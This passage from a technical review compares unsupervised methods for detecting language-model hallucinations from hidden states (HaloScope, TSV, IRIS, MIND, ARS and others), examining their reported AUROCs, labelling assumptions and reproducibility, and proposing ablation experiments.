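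These labels don't depend on outside facts. If a model repeats the same misconception in all 20 samples, the claim gets a label of 0, as a well-known fact would. A high AUROC therefore shows that HaloScope can predict when a model will contradict itself, which is closer to measuring the model's confidence than the truth of its claims. The two are related, since human verdicts on 2,000 claims matched the labels 89.4% of the time, although 22.3% of the claims with high labels were factually correct. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues also tested several detectors against the human verdicts, but not HaloScope.

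The mix of prompts may also help HaloScope. The data combine encyclopedia questions, trivia, requests for explanations and biographies of people ranging from famous to obscure. HaloScope gives every claim in a response the same score, so its AUROC depends entirely on differences between responses. A score that separated biographies of obscure people from other responses could achieve a good AUROC without distinguishing true claims from false ones.

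### The versions of HaloScope differ

| Version | Embedding and layer | Score used | Labels used to choose settings | Final detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues (original) | Last token, tuned layer | Weighted squared projection onto the top directions | 100 validation answers | Network with one hidden layer |
| Li and colleagues | Average over answer tokens, final available layer by default | Length of the projection onto the top directions | Whole training split | Logistic regression |
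| Zhang and colleagues | Last token, layer tuning not described for HaloScope | Projection onto the top directions | 100 validation answers | Network with one hidden layer |
| *PARALLAX* | Not specified | Reconstruction error | Not specified | None described |
| Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues | Hidden states, details not in the main text | One score per response | Not specified in the main text | Not specified in the main text |

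The reconstruction error in *PARALLAX* is the most serious difference. Reconstructing an embedding means keeping only its part inside the top k directions. The error is whatever this leaves out. By Pythagoras, for a centered embedding f,

‖f‖² = (squared length inside the subspace) + (squared reconstruction error).

The original score is a weighted measure of the first part. If all embeddings were the same distance from the average, a larger first part would mean a smaller second part, so with equal weights the two scores would rank the answers in opposite orders.

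The earlier worked example with eight answers shows the effect. With k = 1, the original score has an AUROC of 0.96. The two false answers have squared positions of 49 and 64 along v₁, but their squared reconstruction errors are 1 each. The six true answers have squared errors of 1.44, 2.56, 9, 3.24, 6.76 and 1. Using the squared error as the risk score gives an AUROC of 0.08.

Real embeddings vary in length, so the reversal needn't be exact. With 8,192 dimensions and a small k, the reconstruction error includes thousands of directions that the original score ignores, and it could easily be unrelated to truth. A result near 0.5 would then be weak evidence about the original method. The paper also mentions a rerun with "corrected official code" but doesn't explain how this relates to the description of HaloScope as reconstruction error, so it is unclear which version produced the table.

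The final detector in Li and colleagues' version is linear, so it can't learn the two-sided rule behind the pseudo-labels. In thousands of dimensions, logistic regression can still fit its training answers by using other directions, but that fit may not carry over to new answers. The final detector could therefore be poor even if the pseudo-labels are fairly accurate.

### What explains the drop?

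The newer models still represent the relevant information, since supervised probes on Qwen3-8B do about as well as the one Du and colleagues trained on Llama-2-7b. But that information may account for a smaller share of the variation in the embeddings. When a model reasons at length before answering, the reasoning adds variation, and Zhang and colleagues found that including it sometimes made detection worse. The hallucination rate may also have moved closer to 50%, where the squared score is least reliable, but neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues report that rate for each data set.

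Different labeling methods could account for a large part of the drop. Du and colleagues labeled answers by text similarity, while the newer question-answering tests use a language model as judge. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods on their distilled DeepSeek model's answers to TruthfulQA. A detector trained partly on labels had an AUROC of 69.49 with their usual judge, 72.58 with a different judge, and 92.93 with labels from BLEURT, a text-similarity measure. Another supervised detector rose only from 70.01 to 73.08. These detectors can learn quirks of the labels, so HaloScope might gain less, but the larger increase exceeds HaloScope's entire drop on TruthfulQA.

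Harder labels should lower every detector's score, but the supervised probes' scores have held up. Labels could explain the wider gap only if HaloScope depends more than the probes do on features that raise text-similarity scores, such as length or phrasing. This is plausible because those features vary a lot between answers, and SVD picks out the directions of greatest variation.

Choosing a bad layer probably matters less. In the 2024 tests, adding up the scores from all layers lowered performance by 6 to 13 points, too little to explain drops of 18 to 25. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, SAPLMA does well using the final available layer by default. That result doesn't rule out a bad layer for SVD, because a layer can work well for a supervised probe but poorly for SVD if its activations vary little along the truth direction.

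The 2024 results are unlikely to be due to chance. On TriviaQA, for example, the standard error was only about 1 point. But they may still depend on one labeling rule and one generation of models. Zhang and colleagues' rerun makes this the most likely explanation, since neither the benchmark's linear classifier nor the reconstruction error can account for the rerun's results.

One could separate these explanations by first reproducing the score of 77 with the original code on Llama-2-7b and TriviaQA, then changing one thing at a time.

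| Change | Keep fixed | A large drop would point to |
|---|---|---|
| Relabel the test answers with a judge model | Answers, embeddings and trained detector | The labels |
| Use the final layer, then average over tokens | Answers, labels and classifier | The choice of embedding |
| Replace the network with logistic regression | Answers, labels and pseudo-labels | The benchmark's implementation |
| Switch to Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off, then on | Code, labeling rule and tuning procedure | The newer model or its reasoning |

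Relabeling is the easiest test and should come first, since it needs no new answers or retraining, only about 2,500 verdicts from a judge model. Each run should also report the hallucination rate and the AUROC of a supervised probe on the same embeddings. If the probe stayed near 80 while HaloScope fell to 60, the embeddings would still contain the information about hallucination, and the problem would lie in the pseudo-labels.

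## Can better pseudo-labels or reshaped embeddings improve the method?

HaloScope's weak scores on newer models seem to come mainly from its pseudo-labels, because supervised probes do much better on the same embeddings. Researchers have since tried other sources of pseudo-labels, and have tried reshaping the embeddings to make true and false answers easier to tell apart.

### How can a classifier beat the score that labeled its data?

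Du and colleagues found that HaloScope's classifier beat direct projection on all four benchmarks with Llama-2-7b. Direct projection ranks the test answers by the membership score itself. The classifier's advantage seems odd at first, because all its information about truth comes from that score.

Whether it can happen depends on the kind of mistakes in the pseudo-labels. Suppose the mistakes are random: a rule wrongly flags a share a of the truthful answers and misses a share b of the hallucinated ones, whatever their embeddings. If η(x) is the probability that an answer with embedding x is hallucinated, the probability that the rule flags it is

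a + (1 − a − b) η(x).

With a = b = 0.3, answers whose true probabilities are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have flag probabilities of 0.34, 0.50 and 0.66. The order is the same, so a classifier that learns to predict the flags will rank answers correctly even though 30% of its labels are wrong. However, it needs roughly six times as many answers for the same precision, because the differences shrink to 40% of their original size.

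HaloScope's labeling mistakes are systematic because its rule computes each label from the embedding, so a given embedding is flagged with probability either 0 or 1. A classifier flexible enough to fit those labels perfectly would reproduce the rule, including its mistakes, and more data would only make it match the rule more closely. The classifier can therefore improve on the rule only by fitting the labels imperfectly.

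The earlier example with a gap of 4 between the group averages shows how this could work. If 200 of 1,000 answers are false and SVD finds the right direction, flagging every answer more than 2 units from the center catches 177 of the false ones but also flags 94 true ones, nearly all on the opposite side of the center.

| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Exact copy of the flagging rule | 0.88 |
| Squared position (direct projection) | 0.953 |
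| Linear classifier trained on the flags | 0.998 |

The linear classifier makes the kind of repair suggested earlier. The flagged answers have an average position of 1.4 and the unflagged ones −0.5, so the classifier learns that risk increases to the right. This still works when 40% of the answers are false, even though 44% of the flagged answers are then true.

The classifier might also benefit from the rest of the embedding, since it receives all 4,096 numbers while the score uses at most ten directions. If another direction carries information about truth, and the rule's mistakes are unrelated to an answer's position along it, those mistakes are effectively random for that direction. But the leading directions predict the pseudo-labels perfectly, so training gains little from using any others.

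Two simple experiments could distinguish between these explanations. One is to train the classifier for much longer. If the gain comes from an imperfect fit, this should lower the classifier's AUROC toward that of direct projection. The other is to delete the leading directions from the embeddings before training. If the classifier still does well, the rest of the embedding must be helping.

### Swapping the source of the pseudo-labels

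Du and colleagues also kept the second stage but replaced the subspace score with scores from other detectors, including SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether sampled answers contradict the main one.

| Source of pseudo-labels | Score alone, TruthfulQA | Classifier, TruthfulQA | Score alone, TyDiQA-GP | Classifier, TyDiQA-GP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 52.95 | 57.38 | 48.79 | 52.47 |
| Semantic entropy | 62.17 | 65.98 | 73.89 | 77.06 |
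| CCS | 67.95 | 69.13 | 80.38 | 82.83 |
| Subspace score | lower than classifier | 78.64 | lower than classifier | 94.04 |

In every case, the classifier beat the score that labeled its training data. The gains average 3.8 points for the two sampling methods and 1.8 for CCS. The larger gains for the sampling methods fit the argument about random errors, because a CCS score is computed from the answer's embedding and disagreement between samples is not. But the differences are too small to prove the argument, and Du and colleagues gave the classifiers an advantage by tuning them on validation labels.

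The source of the labels mattered much more than the extra training. The subspace score was the best source on these two benchmarks, but it may not be for newer models. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-8B, semantic entropy alone beat the complete HaloScope method on three of four benchmarks, including TruthfulQA (65.60 to 57.78). Repeating the label swap on Qwen3-8B would show whether HaloScope should now use different labels.

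### A few real labels and a steering vector

The Truthfulness Separator Vector (TSV), from *Steer LLM Latents for Hallucination Detection*, starts with 32 labeled answers for TruthfulQA and 64 for other data sets. It learns one vector v with as many numbers as a hidden state and adds it to every token's hidden state at one layer:

h ← h + 5v.

The later layers process the shifted states as usual, and the last token's state at the final layer, scaled to length 1, becomes the embedding r. Training adjusts v so that truthful and hallucinated answers gather around two separate points, called prototypes. The probability that an answer is hallucinated depends on which prototype is closer:

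p = exp(10 μ_hal·r) / [exp(10 μ_hal·r) + exp(10 μ_true·r)].

The vector is only for detection, so one removes it when the model generates text.

TSV then labels the other answers by optimal transport, which here divides them into two groups in the way that best fits their current probabilities overall. The share assigned to the hallucinated group must match the share of false answers among the labeled examples. With only two groups, this amounts to moving the probability cut-off until that share of answers lies above it.

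For instance, suppose four answers have hallucination probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and half of the labeled examples are false. An ordinary cut-off of 0.5 would label all four as hallucinations. TSV multiplies the log odds by 20 and shifts them all by the same amount, which gives pseudo-labels of about 1, 0.995, 0.005 and 0. It then keeps the 128 answers whose pseudo-labels agree best with the original probabilities. It would probably drop the third answer, because a pseudo-label of 0.005 marks it as truthful while its original hallucination probability was 0.7.

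The results for Llama-3.1-8B show what each part contributes. SciQ contains science questions and NQ Open general-knowledge questions.

| Training | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | SciQ | NQ Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few labels, no steering vector | 52.2 | 50.8 | 54.1 | 50.8 |
| Few labels and steering vector | 80.9 | 80.8 | 82.0 | 71.2 |
| Full TSV, with pseudo-labels | 84.2 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 76.1 |
| TSV with every answer labeled | 85.5 | 87.2 | 88.6 | 78.0 |
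| HaloScope | 70.6 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 62.7 |

Most of the performance comes from the few real labels and the steering vector, and the unlabeled answers add 3 to 5 points. Ordinary embeddings do contain the information, since SAPLMA, the supervised classifier, reached 78.2 on TruthfulQA with them. The first row's result is due to using two prototypes at the final layer, which extract that information poorly.

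About 95% of the pseudo-labels TSV used on TruthfulQA were correct. When the experimenters flipped correct ones at random until 25% were wrong, AUROC fell from 84.2 to 81.3. That is slightly above the 80.9 from real labels alone, so the bad pseudo-labels removed most of the benefit without doing harm. The added errors were random, however, so this test is weak evidence about the effect of systematic errors like those HaloScope makes.

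TSV also uses 100 labeled validation answers to choose its settings, for a total of 132 labeled answers on TruthfulQA. The TSV paper, like the HaloScope paper, doesn't compare its method with an ordinary probe trained on all the labels the method uses.

The same paper has evidence on why HaloScope's scores dropped in later tests. It relabeled the TruthfulQA answers with GPT-4o as the judge instead of BLEURT:

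| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B, BLEURT | Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-7B, BLEURT | Qwen-2.5-7B, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | 70.6 | 63.3 | 81.3 | 63.4 |
| SAPLMA | 78.2 | 70.7 | 81.7 | 67.7 |
| TSV | 84.2 | 75.1 | 87.3 | 87.2 |

The change in the labeling rule could explain much of HaloScope's drop of 7 and 18 points. But it doesn't explain why HaloScope later fell so far behind supervised probes, because SAPLMA, which is one of those probes, also lost 7.5 and 14 points.

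### Asking the model to check the statement

*Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) describes IRIS, which gets its pseudo-labels from a language model's own judgment. The model receives a statement, reasons step by step about whether it is correct, and gives a probability, which is used as the pseudo-label. IRIS takes the embedding from the last token of the model's verification, whereas HaloScope takes it from the original answer.

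A small network then learns to predict the stated probability from the embedding. To limit the effect of wrong labels, training blends each pseudo-label ỹ with the network's current prediction ŷ:

target = βỹ + (1 − β)ŷ.

If the model's label is 0.9, the network predicts 0.3 and β is 0.8, the target becomes 0.78. The network's prediction can thus partly offset a label that doesn't fit the pattern in the others.

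Srey and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to check three collections: simple true and false statements, ChatGPT's responses to difficult questions (HaluEval2), and six models' continuations of Wikipedia articles (HELM). They report accuracy in percent, not AUROC.

| Collection | Model's step-by-step verdict | IRIS | Same embeddings, real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-False | 87.54 | 90.38 | 91.25 |
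| HaluEval2 | 60.77 | 70.57 | 76.74 |
| HELM | 62.12 | 68.43 | 77.80 |

IRIS comes within a point of the result with real labels on simple statements, where the model's own judgments are mostly accurate. On the harder collections, the gap is 6 and 9 points.

Accuracy can also make a detector look better than it is when one label is much more common. On the open-domain part of HaluEval2, IRIS, SAPLMA and the classifier with real labels all scored 93.22%, or 55 out of 59. They may have given every statement the same label. On the biomedical part, IRIS and SAPLMA scored 59.64% and MIND, another unsupervised method, scored 40.36%. These scores add up to 100%, as they would if MIND gave every statement one label and IRIS and SAPLMA gave every statement the opposite label. Reporting AUROC would have revealed whether the methods were labeling every statement the same way.

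IRIS needs very little data. It averaged 84.63% on the True-False collection with 32 training statements, and 86.28% with 32 statements that Llama wrote, half intended as true and half as false. One statement intended as false was that Google's motto is "Don't be evil". Google did use that motto for years, so even statements written to be false can be mislabeled.

*PARALLAX* lists AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.67 for IRIS, but its version of IRIS only compares the model's probabilities of answering "No" and "Yes". That version has no step-by-step reasoning and no trained classifier, so it isn't a test of the method described here.

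### Taking labels from Wikipedia

MIND, which Su, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes its labels from existing text. It cuts off a Wikipedia article, has the model continue it, and compares the names in the continuation with those in the original. A mismatch counts as a hallucination. It then trains a classifier to predict these labels from the model's hidden states.

The rule doesn't require anyone to check the answers, but it treats different answers as false. In an example from Srey and colleagues, a model writes that Marie Curie was the first woman to win a Davy Medal. This is true, but MIND labels it a hallucination because the names don't match. Such errors will be more common when a sentence has many correct continuations, so they aren't entirely random.

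The reported results for MIND conflict sharply. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, it averages 77.52 on question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, 78.40 with Llama-3.2-3B, 75.40 with Qwen3-8B and 78.31 with Qwen3-14B. These averages are 16 to 22 points higher than HaloScope's, and on two of the four models they are even higher than SAPLMA's. In *PARALLAX*, MIND scores between 0.48 and 0.53 on five collections and 0.67 on the sixth.

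These are different methods under the same name. *PARALLAX* describes a reimplementation that gets its pseudo-labels by thresholding entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty, instead of comparing names with Wikipedia. Most of its collections also consist of supplied answers. Srey and colleagues did train on the Wikipedia labels. Their classifier was right about 70% of the time on held-out examples of that kind, but only 51% to 54% on average on their three collections. They couldn't access the models that wrote the statements, so they used Llama's hidden states instead, and MIND wasn't designed to use another model's hidden states.

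MIND's lead in the benchmark is the most encouraging result for any method without correctness labels, and also the one that most needs checking. Li and colleagues list MIND as unsupervised, but they used real labels to choose the settings for their version of HaloScope, which they describe as fitting pseudo-labels. MIND should be rerun with only Wikipedia labels and all its settings fixed in advance before anyone relies on its lead.

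### Reshaping embeddings by whether the answer changes

Answer-agreement Representation Shaping (ARS), by Zhang and colleagues, changes the embeddings before any detector uses them. It is for models that write out their reasoning before answering, and is based on the idea that a small disturbance should be more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

ARS adds random noise to the hidden state of the last reasoning token at the second-to-last layer. The model then writes its answer from the noisy state. ARS repeats this six times per question, and the same model judges whether each new answer means the same as the original.

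The next step is to train a linear projection that reduces each answer's embedding to 512 numbers. It should place the original answer near one that agrees with it and far from those that disagree. If s⁺ is the cosine similarity to the agreeing answer and sⱼ⁻ the similarity to the j-th disagreeing one, the loss is

−log [exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ⁻/τ))],

where τ controls how strongly the loss reacts to differences. With τ = 0.5, an agreeing answer at 0.8 and disagreeing ones at 0.6 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.68. If training moves them to 0.9, 0.1 and −0.2, the loss falls to 0.27.

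All these answers share a question and a line of reasoning. Their common features raise all the similarities together, so the projection can lower the loss by shrinking those features. This may remove some of the topic variation that misleads SVD, much as CCS does by subtracting paired statements. But the remaining variation reflects which answer the model gave, not directly whether that answer was right.

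Detectors then use the projected embeddings in place of the originals, with no extra sampling. These are the AUROCs for Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | HaloScope, original | HaloScope, reshaped | CCS, original | CCS, reshaped | Supervised probe, original | Supervised probe, reshaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 57.78 | 71.03 | 66.85 | 86.64 | 78.66 | 83.66 |
| TriviaQA | 55.73 | 67.89 | 59.24 | 88.54 | 86.64 | 91.62 |
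| GSM8K | 66.24 | 77.49 | 57.98 | 90.37 | 77.88 | 89.88 |
| MATH-500 | 59.81 | 66.79 | 55.64 | 78.66 | 67.03 | 78.17 |

HaloScope gains 7 to 13 points here and 3 to 10 on the distilled DeepSeek model. On Qwen3-8B, it still scores below a supervised probe on the original embeddings in all four rows.

CCS gains much more, although the earlier correction for difference pairs would reduce its two TruthfulQA scores to about 62 and 78. Reducing the number of dimensions with ordinary principal component analysis alone raised CCS on TruthfulQA from 66.85 to 73.26, about a third of the total gain.

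The result for HaloScope is also fragile. Zhang and colleagues varied the number of training passes for the projection on TruthfulQA:

| Training passes | 50 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 500 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope, reshaped | 59.12 | 61.49 | 63.69 | 71.03 | 47.17 | 52.89 |

The median is about 60, only 2.5 points above the original embeddings. Varying the temperature τ or the batch size instead gives medians of about 64. Without labels to tune these settings, a gain of 3 to 7 points is therefore more realistic than 13.

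The tests of different settings also suggest that 71.03 is too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues say they chose the settings on validation data. They tested six values each of the temperature, batch size and number of passes with four detectors, and in all twelve comparisons the best result equals the headline figure. Choosing settings on 100 noisy validation answers would be unlikely to find the best test setting every time, so the test results may have influenced the choice. However, a second random split confirmed a large gain for CCS, from 59.84 to 87.72.

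### Does the theory explain the gain?

Zhang and colleagues support ARS with a bound on detection error that depends on how well an answer's stability predicts whether it is true and how often the projection places agreeing answers closer than disagreeing ones. The bound relies on a lemma stating that if the projection always gets this order right, a function of the original answer's projected embedding can recover that answer's stability exactly.

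This isn't true in general. Suppose two answers have the same projected embedding, but one survives 90% of the disturbances and the other only 10%. Suppose also that, for both answers, the agreeing versions are always closer than the disagreeing ones, so the order is perfect. Any function of the projected embedding still gives both answers the same value, so its average error is at least 0.4. The proof wrongly treats a quantity that can differ between the two answers as a function of their shared embedding.

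The lemma holds if no two answers share an embedding, but then some function could also recover stability from the original embeddings. Either way, the lemma doesn't explain why reshaping helps.

When all six new answers agree with the original, the loss's denominator contains only the agreeing answer, so the loss is exactly 0. The most stable answers therefore have no effect on training. The projection learns only from questions with mixed results, and an experiment is needed to test whether it then separates stable answers from unstable ones.

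### Changing the geometry instead of the labels

PALE replaces the subspace score with a contrastive Mahalanobis score. In general, a score of this kind subtracts an answer's Mahalanobis distance to the hallucinated group from its distance to the truthful group. If both groups have the same covariance matrix Σ_W, the squared terms cancel and leave

2 (m_hal − m_true)ᵀ Σ_W⁻¹ x + constant,

which is Fisher's discriminant. In the running example it would have an AUROC of 0.998 at every hallucination rate, including 50%. But one has to know the two group averages, so the score needs example answers of both kinds, and its quality depends on where those come from.

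*HARP* also uses SVD, but applies it to the model's unembedding matrix, the fixed weights that turn a hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Its directions therefore don't depend on the questions people ask, whereas HaloScope's depend on the topics and the hallucination rate in the collection of answers it decomposes.

*HARP* divides the hidden-state space into a "semantic" part, which encodes wording, and a "reasoning" part, and uses only the reasoning part for detection. This keeps about 5% of the original dimensions, or roughly 200 out of 4,096. It reports an AUROC of 92.8 on TriviaQA, 7.5 points above the best earlier method in its comparison.

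That figure isn't evidence that one can find truthfulness without labels. The decomposition supplies features, but a detector still needs some signal to learn which values indicate a hallucination. One could compute HaloScope's pseudo-labels within the reasoning part to see whether that part varies less with topic and length.

### What happens when the model is confidently wrong?

Each method replaces correctness labels with an assumption, and a false belief that the model holds firmly shows how much the assumptions differ.

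| Method | What replaces the labels | Assumption | A firmly held misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | Distance from the average | False answers are rare and far out | May look like a typical answer |
| TSV | A few real labels, then its own predictions | The labeled answers are representative | Counts as false if someone labels it |
| IRIS | The model's stated confidence | The model can recognize errors | Counts as true |
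| MIND | Names in Wikipedia | A different name means an error | Counts as false if the article contradicts it |
| ARS | Agreement after a disturbance | Wrong answers are less stable | Looks as stable as a true answer |

Suppose a model gives 70 true answers and 30 false ones. Disturbing the hidden state changes 7 of the true answers and 18 of the false ones. The other 12 false answers are misconceptions that never change. A detector that flags every unstable answer has an AUROC of 0.75. If 27 of the 30 false answers were misconceptions, the AUROC would drop to 0.5. More disturbances wouldn't help, because they would only measure the same stability more precisely.

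Better labels don't fully solve this problem. A person or a check against Wikipedia can label a misconception as false, but a detector can learn from that label only if the model's hidden state for the misconception differs from its hidden state for a true answer.

Given this problem, the strong ARS results on TruthfulQA are surprising, since its questions target popular misconceptions. Perhaps the disturbances change most of the Qwen3-8B answers that repeat these misconceptions, or perhaps the projection detects something other than stability. Zhang and colleagues report how well stability alone predicts correctness only for GSM8K, where a simple cut-off was right 80.7% of the time. They don't give the share of GSM8K answers that were correct, so the cut-off could be no better than calling every answer true. Measuring how often the disturbances change true and false answers on TruthfulQA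 would help distinguish between the two explanations, and the training procedure already produces such data.
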